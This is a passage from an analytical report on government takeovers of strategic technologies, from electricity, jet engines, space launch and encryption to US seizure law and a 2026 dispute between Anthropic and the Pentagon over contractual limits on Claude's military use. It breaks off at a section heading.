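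The government pressured Intel before it owned any shares in the company. Stan recounts that President Trump called for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign in August 2025 over his ties to China. A Commerce Department lawyer later told Intel that rejecting the deal would "have consequences" he could not predict, and advised it to consider the value of having the administration on its side. Intel's directors recorded that the terms were unattractive, but approved the deal two days later. The pressure came from the government's power over grants, trade and regulation, which it would keep even if it sold every share.

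Intel has since raised far more from private investors. Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes an August sale of about 242 million shares at $95 each, or about $23 billion. The government's stake may have reassured those investors, but Intel had clearly not exhausted private capital. The sale also reduced that stake to about 8%.

A government can have more power over a company with a smaller stake in it. As a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, the Trump administration demanded a golden share with a veto over company decisions and the right to name a director, according to Fortune (2025). R Street, which opposes government stakes in AI companies, warns that the administration has already used this golden share to stop US Steel from closing a plant in Illinois.

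R Street's three European cases don't fully support its claim that even minority state ownership reliably causes stagnation and political interference. It contrasts slow broadband in Germany, where the state owns part of Deutsche Telekom, with faster progress in Scandinavia. But the Swedish and Norwegian governments also owned large stakes in their national telephone companies, and Norway held a majority. Politics complicated production at Airbus, yet the company has delivered more airliners than Boeing every year since 2019. Renault is R Street's best example. In 2015 the French state raised its stake from 15% to almost 20% and blocked a voting rule the board wanted. R Street calls such control "limitless", but the state agreed later that year to cap its votes on most matters.

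The French state gained much more control by buying Bull than governments did in the Intel and Renault cases. At the time of the state's offer, Bull's owner, Atos, had heavy debts and was selling assets, and Bull was making supercomputers used in France's nuclear deterrent (AFP in Fortune, 2025). Atos kept one business from the original package, which uses AI to analyse video and had supplied more than a third of the package's operating profit (Atos, 2025), so ministers seem to have wanted the strategic computers more than the profits.

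Bull (2026) announced on 31 March 2026 that Atos had completed the company's sale to the French state, which now owns all of it. Two months earlier, Atos' *Bull* (2026) had described the company as on its way to becoming "private" and "independent"; the sale made it independent of Atos but not private. The industry minister, Sébastien Martin, said the sale would keep critical skills in France, particularly for defence. About half of Bull's roughly 3,000 employees work in France, and the company runs what it describes as Europe's only supercomputer factory.

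The French government could have kept buying Bull's computers from a new private owner, as the US government buys its supercomputers from private firms. But that owner might have been foreign, or might have closed the parts of the company that only the armed forces needed. Owning Bull let the government prevent both without having to foresee every decision a new owner might make. Neither war nor a monopoly caused this takeover.

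Bull has grown since the sale. In August 2026 it won a €387.8 million contract for an AI supercomputer in Finland, according to Boursorama's *Supercalculateur* (2026). In October it opened a new building at its factory in Angers, part of an €80 million reconstruction, and announced that it had doubled its production capacity. A reconstruction of that size probably began before the sale, so Atos may deserve some of the credit.

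## Case histories: electricity, jet engines, space launch and encryption

Britain's government took over the country's telegraphs and telephones, but large or militarily valuable technologies do not always pass to the state. Electricity, jet engines, space launch and encryption mattered to governments at least as much, yet their ownership and control turned out very differently, and governments do not own or direct all four.

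### Electricity: the same grid under different owners

Ellul thought that only the state could connect local electricity networks. If so, every country with a connected grid should have a state-run one.

British law allowed public ownership of electricity supply from the start. An Act of 1882 required electricity companies to obtain a licence, capped their prices and let local councils buy them out after 21 years, a period Parliament later extended to 42. Many councils ran their own supply instead. By the 1920s Britain had hundreds of small systems, many of which could not exchange power.

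In 1926 a Conservative government created the Central Electricity Board, a public corporation. The Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926* explains that the board built and ran the National Grid and bought power from selected stations, which companies and councils still owned and operated. The board controlled what these stations produced, so the 1926 Act came close to giving the board operating control of them.

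Connecting the systems saved money because they could share spare generators, whereas each isolated system had needed its own in case of a breakdown. According to IESIS's *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*, a paper from a Scottish engineering institution, the proportion of spare generating capacity fell from 80% to about 15% by 1938. If those figures are shares of peak demand, 100 megawatts of demand required 180 megawatts of capacity before connection and about 115 after. The saving covered three-quarters of the cost of the grid. Generation costs also fell by 24%, though newer power stations would have reduced them somewhat anyway.

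The grid was largely complete by the end of 1935, so the need to connect networks cannot explain why Parliament nationalised the industry twelve years later. Local distribution was still fragmented, which gave reformers a practical argument, but the Labour Party had also promised nationalisation before it won the 1945 election. Councils owned more than half of the undertakings, so the 1947 Act moved much of the industry from one part of the state to another. *Power Failure* (Woodhouse, 2026) instead describes the Act as bringing a range of private corporations under one British Electricity Authority. Private shareholders received government-backed stock based on market prices, while councils got little more than relief from their electricity debts.

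Before the war, companies in France had also built long lines to bring hydroelectric power to Paris. The state nationalised electricity later, through a 1946 law. That law followed a programme that the French Resistance had agreed in 1944, which called for the nation to recover its sources of energy.

American companies connected their networks by contract. In 1927 three private utilities in Pennsylvania and New Jersey agreed to pool their power stations. The pool grew into PJM, which now coordinates the flow of electricity across all or part of thirteen states and Washington, DC. Congress began regulating interstate electricity sales in 1935, but private companies still serve roughly 70% of American customers.

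The US government took over some private electricity networks. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and sell cheap power, and in 1939 the authority and nearby towns bought out the main private utility in Tennessee for about $78 million. But the public system connected with neighbouring private networks and did not replace them.

Ellul was partly right that connected networks need an authority. For decades, Texas utilities avoided connecting across state lines because doing so would have brought them under federal regulation. After a 1965 blackout cut power to about 30 million people, American and Canadian utilities set up a voluntary reliability council. A 2003 blackout affected about 50 million, and two years later Congress made reliability standards mandatory. Both responses tightened coordination without changing who owned the wires.

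Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Generating Board* records that an Act of 1989 allowed the British government to sell the electricity industry, and the National Grid became a separate company in 1990. In 2024 the government paid £630 million to buy back only the business that balances supply and demand. A public body now directs the flow of power over privately owned wires, much as the Central Electricity Board once directed privately owned power stations.

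Power lines cannot move, so all three governments could have taken them. Outcomes differed mainly because of politics and how much of the industry public bodies already controlled.

### Jet engines: one company nationalised, its rivals left alone

Every major air force wanted jet engines in the 1940s, and they were expensive to develop. Britain nationalised Power Jets, which had developed the country's first jet engine, but left production to private firms. A theory of inevitable takeover would predict state ownership of the companies that made the engines.

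Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930 and founded Power Jets in 1936 with two former RAF pilots and an investment firm. The state had a claim on the invention from the start. Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 02 February 1944*), shows that Whittle needed the air minister's consent to dispose of his rights and had to let the Crown use the invention free if required.

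Power Jets ran its first engine in April 1937, but by June 1938 it had only £1,200 left, according to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a chronology of the company. The company also found it hard to approach investors because the project now came under the Official Secrets Act. Government secrecy therefore helped to limit its private funding, whereas Ellul attributed the limits of private money to the expense of the techniques.

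From mid-1939 the state paid all of Power Jets' expenses. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, puts this spending at about £1.3 million by the end of 1943, more than sixty times the private investment. In 1940 the ministry decided to keep Power Jets as a research company and ordered production engines from other firms, of which Rolls-Royce soon became the most important.

Nahum finds two motives for the takeover of Power Jets, Whittle's company. Some officials disliked paying for a company they could not fully control, and one later called Power Jets an "inadequately organised and controlled organ of public policy". Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, wanted a national research centre for jet engines, but wartime Britain had no spare labour or materials to build one. Whittle had urged Cripps to nationalise the whole jet engine industry, because other firms were using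 Power Jets' ideas without having risked their own money. Nahum doubts that Whittle's appeal was decisive, and Cripps nationalised only Power Jets.

According to Hansard's *HC Deb 19 April 1944*, Cripps told the directors of Power Jets that the government would either buy the company or take back the factory it had paid for, which would leave the company idle until after the war. Nahum adds that Cripps threatened to transfer the workers to a new government company and leave Power Jets with its patents. The ministry refused arbitration, and the directors accepted £135,500.

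Whittle's two partners received nearly £47,000 each, and investors who had contributed cash or services got just over three times their money back. Whittle had given up his own shares without payment, though he later received a £100,000 award. Lawyers for one shareholder complained that the directors had sold just as eight years of waiting were about to pay off. The complaint had some merit, since in 1951 the US government paid about £1.4 million, roughly ten times the purchase price, to use the company's patents. However, British taxpayers had funded much of the work behind those patents.

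Cripps was a socialist serving in a coalition government, so some politicians suspected that he would nationalise other aircraft firms. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 26 April 1944*, he told MPs that the purchase was "not a policy" but "a specific case". In Hansard's *HL Deb 14 June 1944*, a minister denied that the government wanted a monopoly or meant to compete with private manufacturers. The Labour government elected in 1945 kept to this position, even while it nationalised coal and electricity.

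Power Jets also tests the idea that firms whose value lies in their staff are safe from takeovers. In peacetime the engineers could have threatened to leave, but wartime powers let the government direct labour. Key staff began leaving in October 1945, and in January 1946 Whittle and sixteen others resigned, so the government kept the factory and patents without many of the people who had made them valuable.

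The US Army got its first jet engines by contract. In September 1941, according to HistoryNet, it gave General Electric the plans for Whittle's engine and asked the company to build fifteen. After the war, the Army strengthened a second supplier, General Motors, by pressing General Electric to license two later designs to it, but took over neither company. The licensing seriously damaged General Electric's engine business, but its engineers kept their knowledge and developed the J47, and the company delivered more than 35,000 of them.

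Britain eventually nationalised its main engine maker. Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in 1971 while developing an airliner engine, and a Conservative government bought its aero-engine business. A later Conservative government sold the business in 1987. Nahum calls the nationalisation "forced and unwelcome". The government had relied on Rolls-Royce for decades without owning it, and took it over only when the company could no longer supply what the country needed.

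### Space launch: from state programme to private supplier

Space launch began as a government technology, so there was no private industry to take over. Its history is instead a test of whether governments keep control of an expensive military technology once they have it, and the US government gave up much of its control.

American companies built the early rockets, but the armed forces and NASA bought them and controlled the launches. In the early 1980s NASA expected its Space Shuttle to carry nearly all American satellites, at subsidised prices that private rockets could not match. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 put the Department of Transportation in charge of licensing private launches, which had previously needed approval from several agencies.

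The licence mattered little while Shuttle launches were so cheap. After the *Challenger* accident killed seven astronauts in January 1986, President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle, and companies that made older rockets gained customers. In 1988 Congress limited launch companies' exposure to very large accident claims, as it had for nuclear power.

NASA later became an important customer of private launch companies. From 2006 it paid SpaceX $396 million to develop a rocket and cargo capsule, with each payment tied to a completed task. In 2011 NASA estimated that developing the Falcon 9 rocket by its traditional methods would have cost nearly $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent about $300 million. The estimate depends on a cost model, but the gap is large enough to support Hart and colleagues' view that private ownership works well when innovation matters and buyers can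 specify what they want. Launch customers can specify the payload, orbit and date in a contract.

SpaceX made 165 of the world's 325 orbital launches in 2025, nearly 51%, according to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026). The table adds national figures from BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* and its editions for the first two quarters of 2026.

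| Period | Launches worldwide | US share | Chinese share | SpaceX's share of spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 325 | 59% | 29% | 85% |
| January–March 2026 | 72 | 65% | 25% | about 86% |
| April–June 2026 | 81 | 58% | 32% | 69% |

Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* gives a slightly different count, listing 330 launch attempts in 2025, 181 of them by the United States. BryceTech's US figure of 193 includes Rocket Lab, an American company that launches mainly from New Zealand, which probably explains most of the gap between the two US figures.

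Most SpaceX flights carry the company's own Starlink internet satellites, so it depends on the government much less than a typical weapons maker does. Meanwhile, the government has become more dependent on SpaceX, which is one of only two companies to have flown missions under the main US military launch programme. The other is United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin (Novelly 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*).

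In October 2026 the Space Force moved six military launches to SpaceX because of problems with ULA's Vulcan rocket, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). On 15 November Vulcan failed to reach orbit with 40 Amazon satellites. *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (Smith, 2026) calls this ULA's first total failure. A third company, Blue Origin, lost a rocket in a launchpad explosion in May and has not yet qualified for these military missions. SpaceX plans to use Falcon 9 less as it moves to its larger Starship rocket.

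The Space Force says it has enough suppliers to change rockets without harming national security. That claim is more plausible over several years than over the next few months. Novelly (2026), in *Blue Origin rocket explosion shows 'fragility' of national-security launch plans*, reports that the Space Force's efforts to encourage competitors have not kept up with demand.

The dependence has already become leverage in a political dispute. During a quarrel in June 2025, President Trump suggested cancelling the contracts of companies owned by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the capsule that carried NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. Neither man carried out his threat, but a contract gives the government much less security if the supplier refuses to perform and has no ready replacement.

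The US government still owns the main launch sites and licenses every flight, so it can pressure SpaceX without taking it over. Private launch has lasted because the government could buy launches, but competition has been weaker than policymakers assumed.

### Encryption: a technology with nothing to occupy

The history of encryption suggests that military value alone is not enough to bring a technology under state control. Governments had stronger military reasons to control encryption than most technologies, because it protects their secrets and can hide those of their enemies. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, dominated the field until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish powerful methods of their own.

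The most important was public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon found a practical version, now called RSA. The sender turns a message, written as a number m, into a coded number c, and the receiver reverses the process:

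c = mᵉ mod n and m = cᵈ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, which is the product of two prime numbers. Anyone may know e and n, but only the receiver knows d. Suppose n = 3 × 11 = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone could work out d from such a small n, but real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, and there is no known practical way to recover them from their product with an ordinary computer.

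In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing encryption research might break arms export rules. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, presented his group's papers at a conference anyway. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two private encryption inventions, one of them by a Wisconsin professor, but lifted both within months after protests. Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to restrain private researchers' ideas was unconstitutional. In 1946 Congress had made nuclear information secret from the moment it was created, but it never passed a similar law for encryption.

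Secrecy would not have kept public-key encryption inside government for long. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered it first and told nobody outside official circles, but American university researchers discovered it independently several years later.

By the 1990s the US government was trying to shape the market instead. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA-designed encryption device for telephones. Each chip had its own secret number, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. With each call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police with legal authority to listen could obtain both halves of the secret number and combine them to recover the key.

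The plan relied on people choosing the chip, and it failed within a few years. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 telephone devices to help create a market, but private buyers had little reason to pay for a product that let the government listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block police access. The chip checked its coded copy of the key using a number with only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false copies until one passed.

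People who wanted encryption already had alternatives. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. The export rules covered software but not printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them back into computers.

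The rules did weaken commercial products. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a message in eight days by trying keys until one worked. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. American companies complained that foreign rivals were selling stronger products, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption with keys of any length after a single review.

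A government that seizes a power station gains its output and deprives the owner of it, but seizing a copy of PGP would have done neither, because every other copy would still have worked. The same is true of AI models that anyone can download. Governments can still pressure companies that provide encrypted services. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the government secretly ordered it to provide access. The order applied to one company and did not stop anyone in Britain from using other encryption software.

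### Which conditions made a takeover more likely?

The four histories suggest three conditions that affect whether a government takes over a technology. The table separates Power Jets from the engine makers because Britain treated them differently.

| Case | Can owners move or copy the main assets? | Rival suppliers | Could the state buy what it needed? | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and French electricity, 1940s | No | Few within each area | Yes, but politicians wanted wider control | Yes |
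| Most US electricity | No | Few within each area | Yes, and it could regulate | No |
| Power Jets, 1944 | Staff could normally leave, but not in wartime | Several | Yes, but it wanted a permanent research centre | Yes |
| British and US jet engine makers, 1940s | Partly | Several | Yes | No |
| US space launch | Partly | Few, and currently unreliable | Yes, while suppliers cooperate | No |
| Encryption | Anyone can copy them | Many, including foreign ones | Yes, but buying did not stop others using it | No |

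Fixed assets make a takeover possible, but not necessarily likely. American power lines were as easy to seize as British ones, yet Britain nationalized its lines and the United States left most of its own in private hands. Widespread copying has a stronger effect on whether a takeover happens, because a government cannot gain exclusive control of something that thousands of people already have. Copying protects the technology more than any particular firm, since a government can still seize a company's offices, computers and unpublished work.

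Competition can strengthen or weaken the case for a government takeover. Competing engine makers gave Britain no reason to nationalise the whole industry, but they also made it safer to take over Power Jets, because a mistake there would not have stopped production. In encryption, strict controls mainly hurt American firms because they had foreign rivals. A government has the most reason to want control of a supplier it cannot replace, but it also has the most to lose if taking over that supplier drives away the staff.

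Buying is usually the easiest way for a government to get a technology for its own use. It works less well when the government wants to stop other people from using the technology, as with encryption, or to reshape a whole industry, as with British electricity. Buying would also fail if SpaceX refused an urgent military launch while its rivals were grounded. The government could then try ordering SpaceX to launch, and would need to take over the company's operations only if that failed.

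## Legal records: what a government may seize and what it must pay

If SpaceX refused an urgent military launch, US officials would need a law that allowed them to send in their own staff to run its rockets, and they would probably have to pay the company. Statutes and court rulings are good evidence of how far a government can go before a judge stops it, but they reveal little about how often officials go that far.

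### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". This takings clause rarely prevents a takeover, because courts interpret "public use" broadly. It mainly determines what the government must pay, which is normally the property's fair market value at the time of the taking. Owners cannot charge more just because the government badly needs the property.

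The clause also covers temporary takeovers. In 1943 the government seized the country's coal mines to end a strike and left the managers in place. It later argued that it owed nothing to one owner, Pewee Coal. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1951, and the government had to cover losses from a wage increase it had approved.

In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that their miners would move to mining more useful metals. The owners lost their income, but in 1958 the Supreme Court refused them compensation because the government had never occupied or used the mines. Officials therefore have a financial reason to prefer restrictions to takeovers, since a restriction can destroy much of a firm's value at no cost to the government.

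A government order for everything a firm makes comes close to a takeover, because it leaves the firm's managers little to decide. In December 1917 the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity that a power company at Niagara Falls could produce. International Paper had a right to draw 730 cubic feet of water per second from the same canal, and it lost that water to the generators. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1931 that the government had to pay International Paper too.

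### Telephones in 1919

In January 1919 South Dakota sued to stop telephone companies from charging higher local rates set by Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General. The fighting had ended before he set them, so the state argued the rates could not be a war measure. It also pointed out that Congress had preserved the states' "lawful police regulations" when it authorised the federal takeover.

In *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the state. The Court held that Congress could use its war power to let the President take over the telephone lines, and that complete control included setting rates and keeping the revenue. It interpreted "police regulations" to mean rules on health, safety and morals, not prices.

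The Court also refused to consider the President's motives or whether the takeover had been necessary. Wilson had taken the wires after the threatened strike was called off, and Burleson had wanted them for years, but neither fact mattered legally. Once Congress has authorised a takeover, owners have little protection if the government's stated reason is a pretext.

The ruling is weaker evidence about what an unwilling owner could win, because the companies had already agreed on compensation and the government's own lawyer argued their side.

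### Steel mills in 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike. Company presidents stayed on as managers for the government, much as telephone executives had in 1918. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No act authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour emergencies. The Court also held that Truman's command of the armed forces did not entitle him to take private property to keep production going.

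Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and lawyers still use the three categories of presidential power in his separate opinion. A President who acts with Congress's authorisation has the most power. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances. A President who acts against Congress's will has the least power, and can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to the President and not to Congress.

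The telephone takeover belongs in the first category. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last because Congress had provided other ways to seize property and Truman had used none of them. The government had called one of them "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

Justice William Douglas reached the same result from the takings clause. He reasoned that a seizure creates a debt, and only Congress can raise the money to pay it, so only Congress can authorise the seizure or approve it afterwards. This argument matters more as the property becomes more valuable.

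*Youngstown* left room for other takeovers. Black accepted that Congress could have authorised this one, and Justice Tom Clark thought a President might act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure. But the case still supports the theory that executive constraints prevent takeovers, because the companies got their mills back even though American troops were fighting and the President thought steel was indispensable.

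### Seizure laws still in force

One law that Truman could have tried is still in the U.S. Code, under the title *Utilization of industry*. It lets the President order goods that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces. If the producer "refuses or fails" to deliver them, the government may take over the plant and run it, but must pay a fair rent. Because the law covers failure as well as refusal, a company that tried its best could still lose its plant. For orders above $25 million, the President must first notify Congress and wait 60 days of continuous session.

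The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* grants a similar power with no waiting period. The power applies only in war or when war is imminent, and only if the producer refuses.

Congress wrote both laws with factories in mind. They clearly cover products such as rockets. Applying them to AI model access over the internet is harder, although the government could argue that a data centre is a plant and a copy of the model is a product.

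Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President separate powers over communications. In a national emergency, the President can close radio stations or put them under government control. Doing the same to wired networks requires a war or the threat of one. The government owes owners just compensation, and those who reject the President's figure can take 75% of it and sue for more. It is uncertain whether these powers cover data centres as well as the cables that connect them.

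When a government grants a licence, it can also reserve the right to seize what it has licensed. The U.S. Code (2015) lets the federal government occupy licensed power projects when national safety requires it, but the government must then return them and pay for their use. Congress could attach a similar condition to licences for AI or space launch.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the President requisition property. Congress let that power lapse on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025), but kept the power to give military orders priority. As the ratchet effect predicts, the government gave up its strongest emergency power and kept a weaker one for decades.

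Congress must periodically renew the Act and has done so at least 53 times (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). It let the Act lapse for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. In November 2025 Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, and in December extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act by five years and limit its use to buy shares in companies (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

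On 8 October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced plans to spend up to $150 million under the Act. The announcement suggests the government still considered its spending powers usable, but gives no evidence about its power to compel.

The Defense Production Act gives the President two powers. The first is to put government orders ahead of a firm's other orders, which officials do routinely. The second is to allocate goods and services on whatever conditions seem necessary, or to make a firm accept a contract. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define it.

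Lawyers disagree about whether the Act can force a firm to make something new. Some federal agencies think it can, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argues that Congress would have clearly said so if it had intended to grant that power. Existing regulations support Baker in part, since they normally let a firm reject an order for an item it does not supply. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of agencies that find sweeping powers in vague laws.

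Even if Baker is right, someone has to decide what counts as a new product. This became a practical question in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. If a government demands an AI model without the company's contractual limits on its use, it can argue that it wants the same product on different terms. The company can reply that the limits are part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government on that point.

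A demand to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. The demand might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision. One specialist quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* expected the government to lose if such an order reached court. But refusing an order is a crime, so a company would probably have to comply while it sued, and the threat alone may change its behaviour.

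### Secrecy, patents and exports

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent application kept secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. Each order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in 2022, some covering inventions made entirely with private money. The inventor can claim compensation but cannot publish the invention or sell it freely. A company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, and frontier AI developers already protect much of their work as trade secrets.

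Patents do not stop the government from using an invention. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the patent owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. In 1918, at the Navy's request, Congress extended this protection to contractors working with the government's consent, making a general rule out of something like the Navy's wartime promise to its radio suppliers. The law covers patents and copyrights but not trade secrets. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can also be property under the takings clause, so a government that took a company's unpublished model could owe a great deal.

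Export controls are cheaper for the government. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send a technology abroad or, in many cases, to share it with foreigners inside the United States. The owner keeps the technology and would find it difficult to win compensation. Such a rule can also cut off domestic customers if the company cannot tell them apart from foreign ones, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

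### Buying the Bell System and buying Anthropic

In November 1918 Burleson put the physical value of the Bell System, AT&T's telephone network, at about $1.2 billion. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. The table compares each figure with US output at the time.

| | Bell System, 1918 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
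|---|---|---|
| Value | $1.2 billion | $1.75 trillion |
| US annual output | about $76 billion | about $32 trillion |
| Value as a share of output | 1.6% | 5.5% |

Relative to the economy, Anthropic would cost about three and a half times as much. But Burleson valued poles, wires and exchanges, while Anthropic's shareholders were mostly paying for profits they expected later.

The price would also depend on the date of the purchase. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offer price, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. Across all the company's shares, that difference is more than $600 billion.

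Burleson proposed to pay for the telephones out of the gap between what private investors earned on them and what the government paid to borrow. Suppose the government borrowed at 4.25%, roughly the rate on its war bonds. A fund that received a fraction *a* of the price each year, and earned the same interest, would reach the full price after 25 years if

a = 0.0425 ÷ (1.0425²⁵ − 1) ≈ 0.023

Investors would therefore have had to earn about 6.6%, which was plausible for an established telephone company. The same plan would be much riskier for Anthropic. At an interest rate of 4.5%, borrowing $1.75 trillion would cost about $79 billion a year, and the company would have to earn more than that to start repaying the purchase price. If important staff or customers left after the purchase, taxpayers would cover the shortfall.

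A takeover would still be possible. The US government could borrow the money if Congress agreed, and it would own a valuable company in return. It could also buy just over half the shares, or take operating control and pay rent. At 5% of the company's value, a year's rent would be about $88 billion, partly offset by whatever the company earned. But the expense explains why officials would try cheaper powers first. Under a priority order, the government pays only the price of the service, and an export restriction costs it almost nothing.

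### Britain and China

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review purchases of companies and of assets such as software and designs. Anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company in a sensitive field, including AI, must notify the government first. Ministers can block a purchase, attach conditions or reverse it. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell at least 86% of a factory in Wales. Ministers cannot use the Act against a firm whose ownership is not changing, or to acquire a firm for the state.

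Parliament can quickly give ministers much stronger powers. On 12 April 2025 it passed a law in a single day that let ministers direct British Steel, and enter its sites if necessary, while the Chinese owner kept the shares. Truman had lacked that kind of authority. British judges cannot strike down such a law, and Britain has no equivalent of the takings clause that guarantees owners full market value. Owners can invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, but in 1986 the European Court of Human Rights allowed Britain to pay less than market value for nationalised aircraft and shipbuilding companies.

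In China, the state can gain influence over a company through special management shares, which usually amount to about 1% of the company and carry rights that an ordinary investor would not get. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The other two can outvote that director, so the purchase was not formally a takeover, but they may hesitate to oppose someone who represents the state.

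China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. It also lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must return and pay for. The Chinese constitution promises compensation for expropriated property, so the written rules resemble American ones. The courts differ more. The steel companies got their mills back within two months because judges were willing to overrule the President, while Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. A Chinese company that expects to lose in court has little reason to make the government use its formal powers, so the state can direct it without a seizure that would appear in legal records.

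## What governments have done about advanced AI

By early December 2026, no government had openly taken over a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. But the US and Chinese governments had decided who could use some companies' models, when a model could be released and, in China, who could buy an AI company. The table sorts the main government actions by the forms of state power applied to earlier technologies.

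| Date | What the government did | Form of state power |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 onwards | Chinese state bodies bought small stakes in AI companies | Equity stake |
| February 2026 | US officials threatened to make Anthropic supply its models without limits on their use | Compulsory order, never issued |
| February–March 2026 | The US barred Anthropic from federal and military work | Buying power |
| April 2026 | China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus | Compulsory order |
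| 2 June 2026 | The US set up a voluntary review of new models | None, on paper |
| 12 June 2026 | The US told Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models | Compulsory order |
| 26 June 2026 | At the US government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 | A request that worked like a licence |

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the later dispute between them is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The ruling, in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, sets out the facts neither side disputed.

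Anthropic's terms already allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration had renamed the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

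Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, Anthropic thought AI made possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not have met its concern.

The department cared more about who made the decision. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In his view, a supplier that added its own limits was claiming a veto over the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, he had good reason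 to object, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. Anthropic replied that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its two limits concerned broad areas of use.

The theory of incomplete contracts helps to explain why the "any lawful use" clause mattered so much. Such a clause gives the customer decisions that would otherwise fall to the owner, so the department was trying to get by contract much of the control it would have gained by owning the model.

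### The ultimatum and the ban

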